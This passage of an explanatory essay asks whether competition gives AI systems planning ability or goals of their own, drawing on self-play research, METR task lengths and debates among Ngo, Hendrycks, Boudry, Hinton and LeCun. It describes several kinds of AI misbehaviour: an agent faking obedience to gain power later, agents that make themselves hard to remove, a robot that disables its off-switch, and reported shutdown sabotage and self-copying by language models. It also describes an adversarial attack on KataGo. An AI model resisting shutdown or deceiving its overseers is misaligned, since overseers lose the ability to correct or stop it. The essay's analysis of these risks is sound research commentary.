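where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right answer therefore earns less credit when more of the others are right. But all eight come from the same policy, and the problem does not change as the model improves. There is no adapting rival, and therefore no autocurriculum.

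Training on human text also avoids the exploration problem that competition was supposed to solve. A network with random weights would never produce a correct proof by chance, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. R1-Zero could already solve about one in six math competition problems before reinforcement learning began, because it had been trained on a great deal of mathematical text.

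The length of the tasks that models can finish gives some idea of how far this general approach has gone. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, including GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves an increase of about seventyfold. METR's periodically updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May.

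The highest figures are rough because the newest models complete almost everything in the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success, and a model might complete a long one by reacting sensibly at each step, without much planning. Still, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending, which fits the view that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent gain.

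This evidence is incomplete. DeepSeek's recipe shows that a model can learn to reason without rivals, but Anthropic's models achieved the longest of these task lengths, and the leading laboratories do not publish their full recipes. Those models may have trained partly against copies of themselves or on problems that another model wrote, and nobody outside the companies can currently rule that out.

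Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, did not think large language models (LLMs) were learning through self-play as of October 2025. "There's no equivalent of self-playing LLMs", he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview. He had left OpenAI the year before, so his opinion was informed but not based on inside knowledge of the latest models. If he was right, language models had improved a great deal without self-play. But Karpathy considered its absence a gap in the technology. He called self-play extremely powerful, cited the role of competition in evolution, and expected someone to make it work for language models.

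### The defenders' reply

Supporters of competition can answer that rivalry between people indirectly helped train language models. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, population pressure, arms races and social relationships drove the human culture that produced the training text. Much of that text records people trying to outdo one another, such as legal arguments, annotated chess games and histories of wars. A model trained on it learns strategies that people worked out against real opponents.

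This is a fair point about where the ability came from, but it doesn't show that AI systems need rivals of their own. A person can learn a good deal of chess from books by grandmasters without entering a tournament. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues stress that the text is also a product of cooperation. In a related point about culture, Byrnes argues that sharing ideas and listening to other people's ideas each did early humans little good without the other. AI developers avoid this problem because the ideas are already written down.

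The defenders' argument is stronger when the written record is no longer enough. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics. The model could not have predicted the result because nothing in its data suggested it. They expect human output to become a bottleneck as models consume text faster than people write it. Models can't easily fill the gap by writing their own training text, since early experiments found that repeatedly training a model on its own output gradually removes the rarer kinds of material.

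Reinforcement learning on fixed problems runs into a similar limit. If all eight of a model's answers to a problem are right, each gets exactly the average reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that has mastered its problem set needs harder problems, and human experts can write only so many. A model could also learn from laboratory experiments or from the results of its work for users. Still, this is the "problem problem" at a much higher level of ability than when Leibo and colleagues first described it. Karpathy suggested to Patel that one language model could write increasingly difficult problems for another to solve.

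## Would competition give an AI system ends of its own?

If developers run short of problems and use a system's rivals as a source of new ones, competition could affect the system's goals as well as its abilities. Some researchers think a system would acquire ends of its own while training among rivals. Others think such ends would emerge later, as some systems spread and others disappear. Sceptics reply that people control which systems spread, or that rivalry doesn't affect a system's aims.

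### Motives that training reinforces

Ngo worries that under his two-stage picture of training, designers would have little control over the agents' motives, because they reward the agents only for gathering virtual food. The designers could also penalise bad behaviour, but Ngo points out in *Multi-agent safety* that it is unclear what counts as bad in a world whose tasks have no value in themselves. For example, taking a rival's virtual food might be theft or just good play.

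Gathering resources and building coalitions help in nearly all contests, so Ngo expects training to reinforce both throughout the long first stage, until they become core motives. Training would not strengthen many other motives consistently, because they help in some contests and hurt in others.

Ngo imagines developers taking such an agent and briefly training it to run a company, a job in which they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its motive to amass resources. Or it might keep the motive and work out that it can amass more in the long run by acting as an obedient chief executive until it has more power. At first, observers couldn't tell which had happened. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive means undoing a very long period of reinforcement. He compares the motive to people's basic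 biological drives, which are also hard to train away.

His remedy is to teach the agents obedience during the first stage. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many of the instructions should oppose the agents' motives. For instance, an agent ordered to give away food would learn that obeying brings a reward even when hoarding doesn't.

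A commenter objected that the same problem would recur. If agents learn to protect themselves and gather resources before they learn to follow instructions, they may follow instructions only as a means to those ends. By Ngo's own reasoning, it is easier for agents to learn that following instructions serves their existing goals than to learn a new fundamental goal. Another commenter added that agents that obeyed only out of fear of death would have no reason to obey once they left the simulation.

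Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped timing would help. He thought instructions that begin 20% of the way through training should shape an agent's motives more than a new job that begins at 99%. He noted that the last 10,000 years of civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals, so human evolution is a case of very late retraining.

Ngo's "one extra inference" also requires the agent to have a motive general enough to cover company funds as well as virtual food, and to understand that people are judging it and may later give it more power. A network that learned to collect food in a game may have learned only to approach food in that game. Ngo himself argued that skills learned in games have mostly not carried over to other settings, and the same could be true of motives.

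Ngo's account makes a distinctive prediction. Suppose developers train two systems to equal ability, one among rivals and one without them, and then give both the same final training. The system trained among rivals should be more inclined to gather resources that its job doesn't require. The difference would be smaller if the other system had been trained in a harsh environment, since Ngo thinks that could instil similar motives.

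### Variants that spread

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition could produce selfish AI systems even if nobody wanted them and no training run instilled a selfish motive. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. In his account, companies and governments adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and they hand over more and more decisions to keep up. An agent that will deceive people or bend rules has more options than one that won't, so Hendrycks expects it to win more often and firms to copy the winners.

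The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population have to differ, later individuals have to inherit some of those differences, and the differences have to affect how well individuals survive and multiply. The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software.

An invented example shows how quickly selection could act. Suppose one business agent in 1,000 makes itself awkward to remove, perhaps by storing the firm's records in a format that only it can read. If awkward agents leave 10% more copies per generation than ordinary ones, then after n generations the ratio of awkward agents to ordinary ones is

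(1/999) × 1.1ⁿ

The awkward agents become the majority after 73 generations. That takes 73 years if a generation is a yearly product release, but only about three days if agents make new copies every hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, which is much of the reason he is concerned.

AI systems vary, as evolution requires, because companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. Copying errors give living things a steady supply of small changes, but computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation in AI comes from people or from systems that modify themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with variation that its descendants inherit, provided that other software runs and trains it, much as a virus relies on a host cell to reproduce. But a lineage can end up copying itself perfectly,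 and then it stops evolving.

AI systems also meet the condition of inheritance, though they inherit traits differently from animals. Developers reuse code, data and weights from earlier systems, but they also borrow from competitors and sometimes start from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that so much borrowing weakens natural selection, because a useful trait no longer stays with the descendants of the system that first had it. But AI systems could pass on what they learn during use, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, cites this as a reason to expect fast evolution.

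AI systems also differ in how well they survive, as some gain millions of users and others soon disappear. This condition matters most to Hendrycks's conclusion, but it doesn't explain why some systems do better. The hard-to-remove agents in the example would spread only if customers didn't notice the problem or decided it was too expensive to fix. If customers checked for it before buying, the same three conditions would favour agents that are easy to remove.

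Hendrycks has a reason to expect AI systems to be selfish anyway. Animals mostly make sacrifices for relatives, or for others who may return the favour. AI systems are not our relatives, and once they are far more capable than people, they may have little to gain from our help.

Even if he is right, a "selfish" system in this sense may have no ends at all. Selection favours whatever spreads, and a companion program that users find painful to delete would spread without pursuing anything. Boudry and Friederich compare it to cocker spaniels, whose floppy ears led people to breed more of them. Describing the spaniels' genes as manipulating their owners explains nothing. Selection would give systems ends of their own only if the variants that spread made plans aimed at their own survival.

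Hendrycks's argument therefore predicts that later generations of AI systems will be harder to remove than earlier ones, even if developers never train any of them against a rival and never change their training methods.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of it, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Competition to reproduce can thus favour the opposite of selfishness when someone with foresight chooses which individuals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect selfishness only from blind selection, in which nobody makes that choice.

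An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are so far domesticated by this test. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select the deadliest drones, but the drones' aggression would serve an aim that people had set.

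Boudry and Friederich argue that selection in a market need not be blind, even though no single company controls the overall result. Their example is aviation, which became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments required it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failings at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings poorly. But they note that breeders selected for the traits they wanted long before anyone knew about DNA.

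The comparison with breeding has a weakness, though. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin observed that people can select only "external and visible characters". Similarly, developers who discard the models they catch lying will still keep one that lies undetected.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether a system could work out how people are selecting it and hide its selfish motives. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument from selection was supposed to explain. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This answers Hendrycks but not Ngo, who explains the motive's origin separately. If long training among rivals can make a system selfish, developers may then select the systems that best hide their selfishness.

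The comparison with domestic animals would fail if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision. Systems that secured computing time and avoided deletion would then leave more copies, whatever people wanted. This could happen by accident or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled "Robotic Park" in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. However, a very capable system that escaped human control might design its successors deliberately, and then the result would depend on its aims rather than on blind selection.

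Boudry restated the case in 2026 in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. He conceded that unsupervised competition between highly intelligent systems could produce a drive for self-preservation, and he thought a ban on self-replicating AI was probably justified.

The same year, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems might soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the danger was. They noted in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that he agreed that uncontrolled evolution was a threat, and argued that uncertainty about its timing was no reason to delay precautions.

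The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon people could lose control of reproduction. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that this will be hard to settle until people agree on how to measure that control. Many arrangements would fall between breeding and an open ecosystem. For example, a company might let an agent start copies of itself whenever it is busy, but require company approval for every change to the agent's instructions.

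Boudry and Friederich's view can be tested without an exact boundary. An experiment could compare two populations of agents that compete equally hard, one in which people choose which agents to copy and one in which the agents copy themselves. On their view, selfish ends should emerge only in the second population. Hendrycks would expect selfish ends in both if the people were choosing under commercial pressure.

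### Capable planners without rivals

Other researchers think a system's aims don't depend on whether it has competed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. The instinct to survive came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

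Elephants are intelligent, yet females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since the same species shows both patterns, high intelligence alone does not explain the urge to dominate.

An older argument, which also doesn't depend on rivals, reaches a different conclusion. The AI theorist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable planner will have reasons to stay running, gain resources and protect its goals from change, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the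 goals people gave it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. In a public exchange with LeCun, which the French site Parlons Futur reprints in part, Russell stressed that the robot needs no survival instinct, only the desire to fetch the coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch takes time that reduces the reward by 0.02. Its expected reward is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. Disabling the switch gives the higher expected reward whenever that reduction is smaller than the chance of a shutdown.

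In the Human Progress essay, Boudry answers that developers could give AI systems different goals. They could tell a system to pursue a goal only while it is running, and set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In the coffee example, disabling the switch would then earn 0 instead of 0.98, so the robot would leave the switch alone. But training may not give a system exactly the goal its designers wrote down. A commenter on the Human Progress newsletter raised this problem, and Ngo's chief executive is an example of it.

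In the Quanta Magazine article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that people don't reason as Hinton expects machines to. Someone fetching coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good reply to the claim that every intelligent agent will go to such extremes, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that an agent will sometimes avoid shutdown when doing so is easy and helps with its task.

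Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, argued in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* (written as TurnTrout) that the 2019 exchange between Russell, LeCun and others had missed this question of degree. He thought they should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, or how likely a system is to learn to seek it. These are separate questions. In the coffee example, disabling the switch may be the best policy, but a robot that never tries it during training won't learn to do it.

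Zador and LeCun thus agree with Hinton that training against rivals isn't what would make a system want to survive. All three would expect a system that plays chess against itself and an equally capable system that learns from text to respond to shutdown in the same way. On Zador and LeCun's view, neither would resist unless someone gave it a reason to, whereas on Hinton's view, both would resist if they were capable enough and a shutdown would prevent them from finishing their work. Zador and LeCun's argument allows for Boudry's exception, because it depends on the absence of natural selection, and self-copying machines competing in a tournament would undergo natural selection.

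Hinton's argument also doesn't show that a system would have ends of its own. A robot that protects itself to deliver coffee is still pursuing the goal someone gave it. It could be very dangerous, but it would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine would have to value its existence for its own sake to really care about surviving. He argues that this would take something like a living body, which falls apart unless its own activity maintains it. A language model's replies don't help keep the model in existence. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which overheats if it uses them too much. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a machine wouldn't need a rival to care about itself, but developers would have little use for it.

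### Telling an end from a means

One way to tell an end from a means is to see whether the behaviour persists when it no longer serves the assigned goal. For example, a tester could tell the coding agent with the rented servers that its work speeding up the website is finished, that nobody needs the servers, and that it may give them up at no cost. If it gives them up, they were probably a means, but if it keeps them, they may have become an end.

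In his replies to commenters on the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry gives the example of a self-destructing drone that has to find its target and then blow itself up. It might dodge gunfire on the way, but that would only show that it needs to reach the target. If it got there and then flew away to save itself, survival would have overridden its assigned goal.

Most evidence of a survival drive in AI systems comes from cases where survival serves the task. Hinton has told audiences about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then given it information on how to copy itself. Copying itself was therefore a step towards the goal they had set.

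Another commenter on Boudry's essay cited larger experiments by Palisade Research, which tested 13 language models in more than 100,000 trials in 2025. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some sabotaged it in up to 97% of trials. Boudry replied that the models' behaviour varied with the wording of the prompt, which suggested role-play rather than a lasting desire to survive. The commenter answered that a model doesn't need a lasting desire to resist shutdown in a particular case.

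Both points are reasonable, but the experiments don't show whether the models resisted shutdown as an end in itself or as a means of finishing their work, because they still had work to finish. A more informative trial would let a model finish its task before the shutdown, or give it a task that it could complete only by shutting down. If it still resisted under many differently worded prompts, that would be much better evidence that it valued survival for its own sake.

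Even then, the coding agent might be keeping the servers only because it misunderstood the message, or because training had given it a habit of never releasing them. The tester could check by restating that the job was over and blocking the agent's usual way of renewing the servers. An agent acting from habit would probably stop when the renewal failed, while one that valued the servers would look for another way to keep them.

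Deception is harder to rule out. Ngo's chief executive would hand over its resources during a test if it thought this would earn it control of more later. To detect this, a tester would have to give it a chance to keep something valuable when it believed that nobody was watching and that obedience would bring no later benefit.

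## Does competition produce planning, or only habits that beat the current opponent?

Ngo's chief executive would need to be able to plan to fake obedience, and the hope that competition builds general ability also depends on planning. But an agent can beat a rival repeatedly using only a well-tuned habit.

Suppose the runner in the walled yard always goes left around the pillar when the chaser comes from the right. It keeps escaping, so an onlooker might think it is planning. Then someone builds a short wall that turns the left side into a dead end. A runner acting from habit goes left and gets caught, while one that works out where each route leads goes right.

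### What would count as evidence

The extra wall tests how the runner copes with an unfamiliar position. A planner should play well in positions it never met in training, because it can work out the consequences of its moves. The test isn't perfect, since a broad enough habit, such as running towards open space, would also save the runner.

Researchers can also look for evidence of planning inside the network. If an agent chooses a move because of what it will do two moves later, the network's internal activity should contain some trace of that later move. A network can carry information that it never uses, so researchers also have to alter the trace and see whether the agent's choice changes.

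Another check is to test the agent against opponents who play strangely. A habit that works against normal players may fail against them, but a planner should adjust. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an agent may look ahead correctly and still misjudge the position it reaches.

### Six phases of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a striking sequence of strategies that agents developed by playing hide-and-seek in a world with simulated physics. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps, and the layout of walls and rooms varied from game to game. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

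Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. At every later step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward concerned boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by self-play and went through six phases:

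1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away.
2. Running was a poor defence against seekers that gave chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to drag boxes together or against walls and lock them, which made a fort.
3. The forts shut the seekers out. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to a fort and jump in.
4. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to find a reply. They dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
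5. The seekers could no longer move the ramps, but they could still climb them. By about 380 million games in total, they had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. This relied on a quirk of the simulator, in which an agent could push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes they weren't using, as well as the ramps, before building their fort.

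Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last phase, so box surfing surprised them. They doubted that the game as built would produce a seventh phase.

With the standard settings, agents reached the ramp defence after 132 million games, or nearly 32 billion steps, which took 34 hours on a large computing system. Runs that used much smaller batches of experience for each update never settled on a solution. Only during training, the part of the system that predicted future rewards also received all the information that walls hid from the agents. Without this information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past using ramps.

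The full sequence of phases required a varied world as well as a rival. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two phases appeared, and the hiders either ran or used boxes as moving shields.

### Which phases needed foresight

Running and chasing could be simple reactions to what an agent sees. Building a fort looks more like planning, because the hiders do it before the chase begins, when it brings no reward. Locking a ramp looks even more far-sighted, because it guards against a move that no seeker has yet tried in that game.

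But reinforcement learning can build such routines in an agent that foresees nothing. The training reduced the value of a future reward by 0.2% for each step of delay, so a reward that arrived when the chase began, 96 steps into the game, still counted for about 83% of its full value at the first step (0.998⁹⁶). If hiders did better in games where one of them happened to lock a ramp early, training made early ramp-locking more likely. Eventually a hider could lock ramps on sight without anticipating the chase.

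The slow pace of learning suggests that the agents found their strategies by trial and error. A hider that understood why the seekers had got in could have worked out the ramp defence after a few defeats, but the hiders needed millions. This doesn't rule out planning in the finished agents, because an agent may need a long time to learn how to plan.

The hiders' teamwork can be interpreted in the same two ways. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Teammates also often brought separate boxes to the building site. They might have been following a shared plan, or each hider might have learned to pick a box that no teammate was holding.

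The agents had trained with at most three hiders and always two ramps, but their performance fell only gradually when the researchers raised the numbers to six hiders or four ramps. A fixed routine for two particular ramps would have failed with four, though a rule such as "lock every ramp you see" would have worked.

In a separate version of the game, hiders could eat food that reappeared in a new place within a central square each time they finished it. After about 45 billion steps of training, they learned to build a fort that enclosed every place the food might appear. This is probably the most far-sighted behaviour in the experiment, but when the researchers widened the square from a fifth to a quarter of the width of the play area, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

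### Curiosity and transfer as comparisons

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without the game and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward was 0.1/√N, where N was the number of times the agent had been in that situation, so the first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth earned 0.01.

The results depended on what counted as a situation. If only the positions of the boxes counted, the agents explored widely and moved the boxes a lot. If rotation and speed counted too, the agents moved the boxes much less, probably because almost any small movement then produced a new situation. A second kind of curiosity reward, based on how poorly one network could predict another's output, did only slightly better with the full description of the world. Hide-and-seek got agents to use objects without a person choosing which features mattered. That is an advantage of competition as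 a source of useful behaviour, but we can learn little about planning from it.

The researchers then gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared them, after further training on each task, with curiosity-trained agents and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks:

- finding and locking a box, then returning to the starting point;
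- locking four boxes in an order that the agent had to discover;
- placing boxes on marked sites.

On a fourth task, which involved remembering how many boxes had disappeared to each side, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents. The fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, was the most like building a fort. But the hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

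The researchers also tested agents saved at different phases. Those from the sixth phase did 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning, so their memory or navigation had improved. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse their way of perceiving the world but not their skills, because those were too closely tied to the original game. If the hiders had understood what makes a good fort, they should have had a head start in building a shelter.

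### Longer games and larger crowds

Earlier and contemporary experiments are similarly ambiguous. Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers and footballers learned skills such as ducking a charge and fooling a goalkeeper. Ducking a charge takes balance and timing, but no thought beyond the next moment. Fooling a goalkeeper is more suggestive of planning, because a feint works only through its effect on the other player. But a kicker could learn that a certain leg movement tends to precede a goal without having any idea what the goalkeeper expects.

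Pairs of those agents that trained together adapted to each other's style and did badly against opponents with a different one. Training each agent against several opponents reduced the problem. One wrestler could also keep its balance in simulated wind, which it had never encountered before, but this is not evidence that planning transfers to new situations.

OpenAI Five is harder to explain as a set of quick reactions. It learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. The system makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, and players often have to give something up early for an advantage much later. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no built-in search, so its network chose each action directly from its observations and memory.

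This proves that an agent can play well over long periods without a search algorithm written by engineers, but not that the agent planned. OpenAI gave the system smaller rewards along the way for things such as collecting resources, which shortened the gap between an action and its reward. The network may also have relied on recognising promising situations.

In Neural MMO, agents foraged for food and water on a shared map and could fight one another. The researchers varied how many agents trained together. Agents from larger populations spread further across the map, and they did better than agents from smaller populations when both were put in the same world. Crowding changed what the agents learned, but moving away from others is a good response to crowding that requires very little foresight.

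### Looking for plans inside a chess network

Behaviour alone often fits both explanations, planning and habit, so some researchers have examined the networks themselves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally uses a built-in search, but they examined its network without the search. The network processes the current position once and picks a move, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

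In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it foresees the checkmate, information about h4 should already affect that choice, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's second move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could disturb one square at a time by replacing its numbers with those from a slightly altered position. They did this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. Disturbing the square where the player's second move would land had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from two squares that were bound to matter, such as the one where the first move landed, every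 other square had less than a third of that effect on average.

They also trained a simple decoder to predict the player's second move from the network's activity before the player had made its first. The decoder was right 92% of the time. The same method was right only 15% of the time when applied to an untrained network, so the decoder wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

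This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it is less clear that competition produced it. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied never played a game during its own training. It learned from self-play positions to match the output of a search that an earlier network had used. Engineers had written that search to look ahead, so the best way to predict its choices may have been to learn to look ahead too.

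The same network also has habits that can override its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of the network ranked highest. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move highest but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead was working normally in these cases. 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which works well in ordinary positions. When they pushed the network's internal activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. A system can therefore find the winning move and still play a different one out of habit.

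### A planner that never had a rival

The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle with no opponent. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game over 250 million steps. The agent had no built-in search procedure and no built-in model of what its actions would do.

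Under one definition, planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts.

To look for plans, they trained a decoder on the network's activity. For each square of the grid, the decoder predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. When they drew these predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets.

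The routes changed as the network kept computing, which suggests that it was evaluating them. In some levels it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. It also seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, its internal plan became a more accurate forecast of its later actions. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared.

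For the third condition, the researchers edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take, and the start of the long route as its next step. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. Random changes of a similar size had this effect in about 30% of trials. Similar edits made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

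This result is stronger evidence of planning than anything from hide-and-seek, where the researchers measured only behaviour. It shows that planning can arise without a rival when mistakes have lasting consequences. The network's design also helped, because its internal layout matched the grid and it ran three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a more ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

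Competing with rivals might still make planning more likely or more advanced. Neither the chess research nor the Sokoban study compares matched agents trained with and without an opponent, so they don't show how much a rival contributes to planning.

### Superhuman Go programs and odd opponents

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by self-play and looks ahead with a built-in search, but neither made it robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

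The attacker beat KataGo by provoking serious blunders, not by playing good Go. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then encircles the surrounding ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without extra training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

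Defences have only partly helped. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained specifically against the attack.

KataGo does plan, but its search relies on a network to evaluate the positions it reaches. That network learned from games between copies of KataGo, which gave it little training in recognising that a ring of this kind could be in danger, and the copies did not exploit that weakness. Searching further ahead doesn't help much when the evaluation at the end is wrong.

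The attacker is an even clearer example of an agent learning a habit that beats one opponent. It faced a fixed version of KataGo, so it could keep exploiting the same mistake without needing to become good at the game. An adapting rival might have forced it to learn more, although KataGo itself trained against an adapting rival for millions of games, and this did not expose all of its weaknesses.

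### Teaching a language model to look ahead

Language models can also learn from games played by other systems. The SPIRAL method has a language model play against itself. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) instead had small expert programs play the games. Each expert learned one of four board games by self-play: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello or Tic-Tac-Chess. It chose its moves with a built-in search that ran 50 simulations per decision.

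Software then turned the experts' decisions into written explanations. Each explanation gave the chosen move and could include one alternative and one reply by the opponent. The software first replayed the moves to check them. The student language model was given only the board, the rules and the legal moves, and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the student was also given the explanation. Training shifted the student's choice of each piece of text towards what the frozen copy would have chosen.

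The researchers compared this with a control in which the student learned in the same way from a program that followed fixed rules of thumb and did not search. They tested the models on 15 board games outside the training set. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Student model | Before training | Taught by rules of thumb | Taught by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15 | 35 | 45 |
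| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7 | 55.8 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 50 | 50 |

Qwen3-4B-Base tripled its win rate with the search experts, a gain of 30 percentage points, but it gained 20 points with the control, which used no search. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 with the search experts and to 33.9 with the control. In the other three cases, the two kinds of teaching led to mathematics scores within half a point of each other. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice at reading a board, following rules and answering in the required form.

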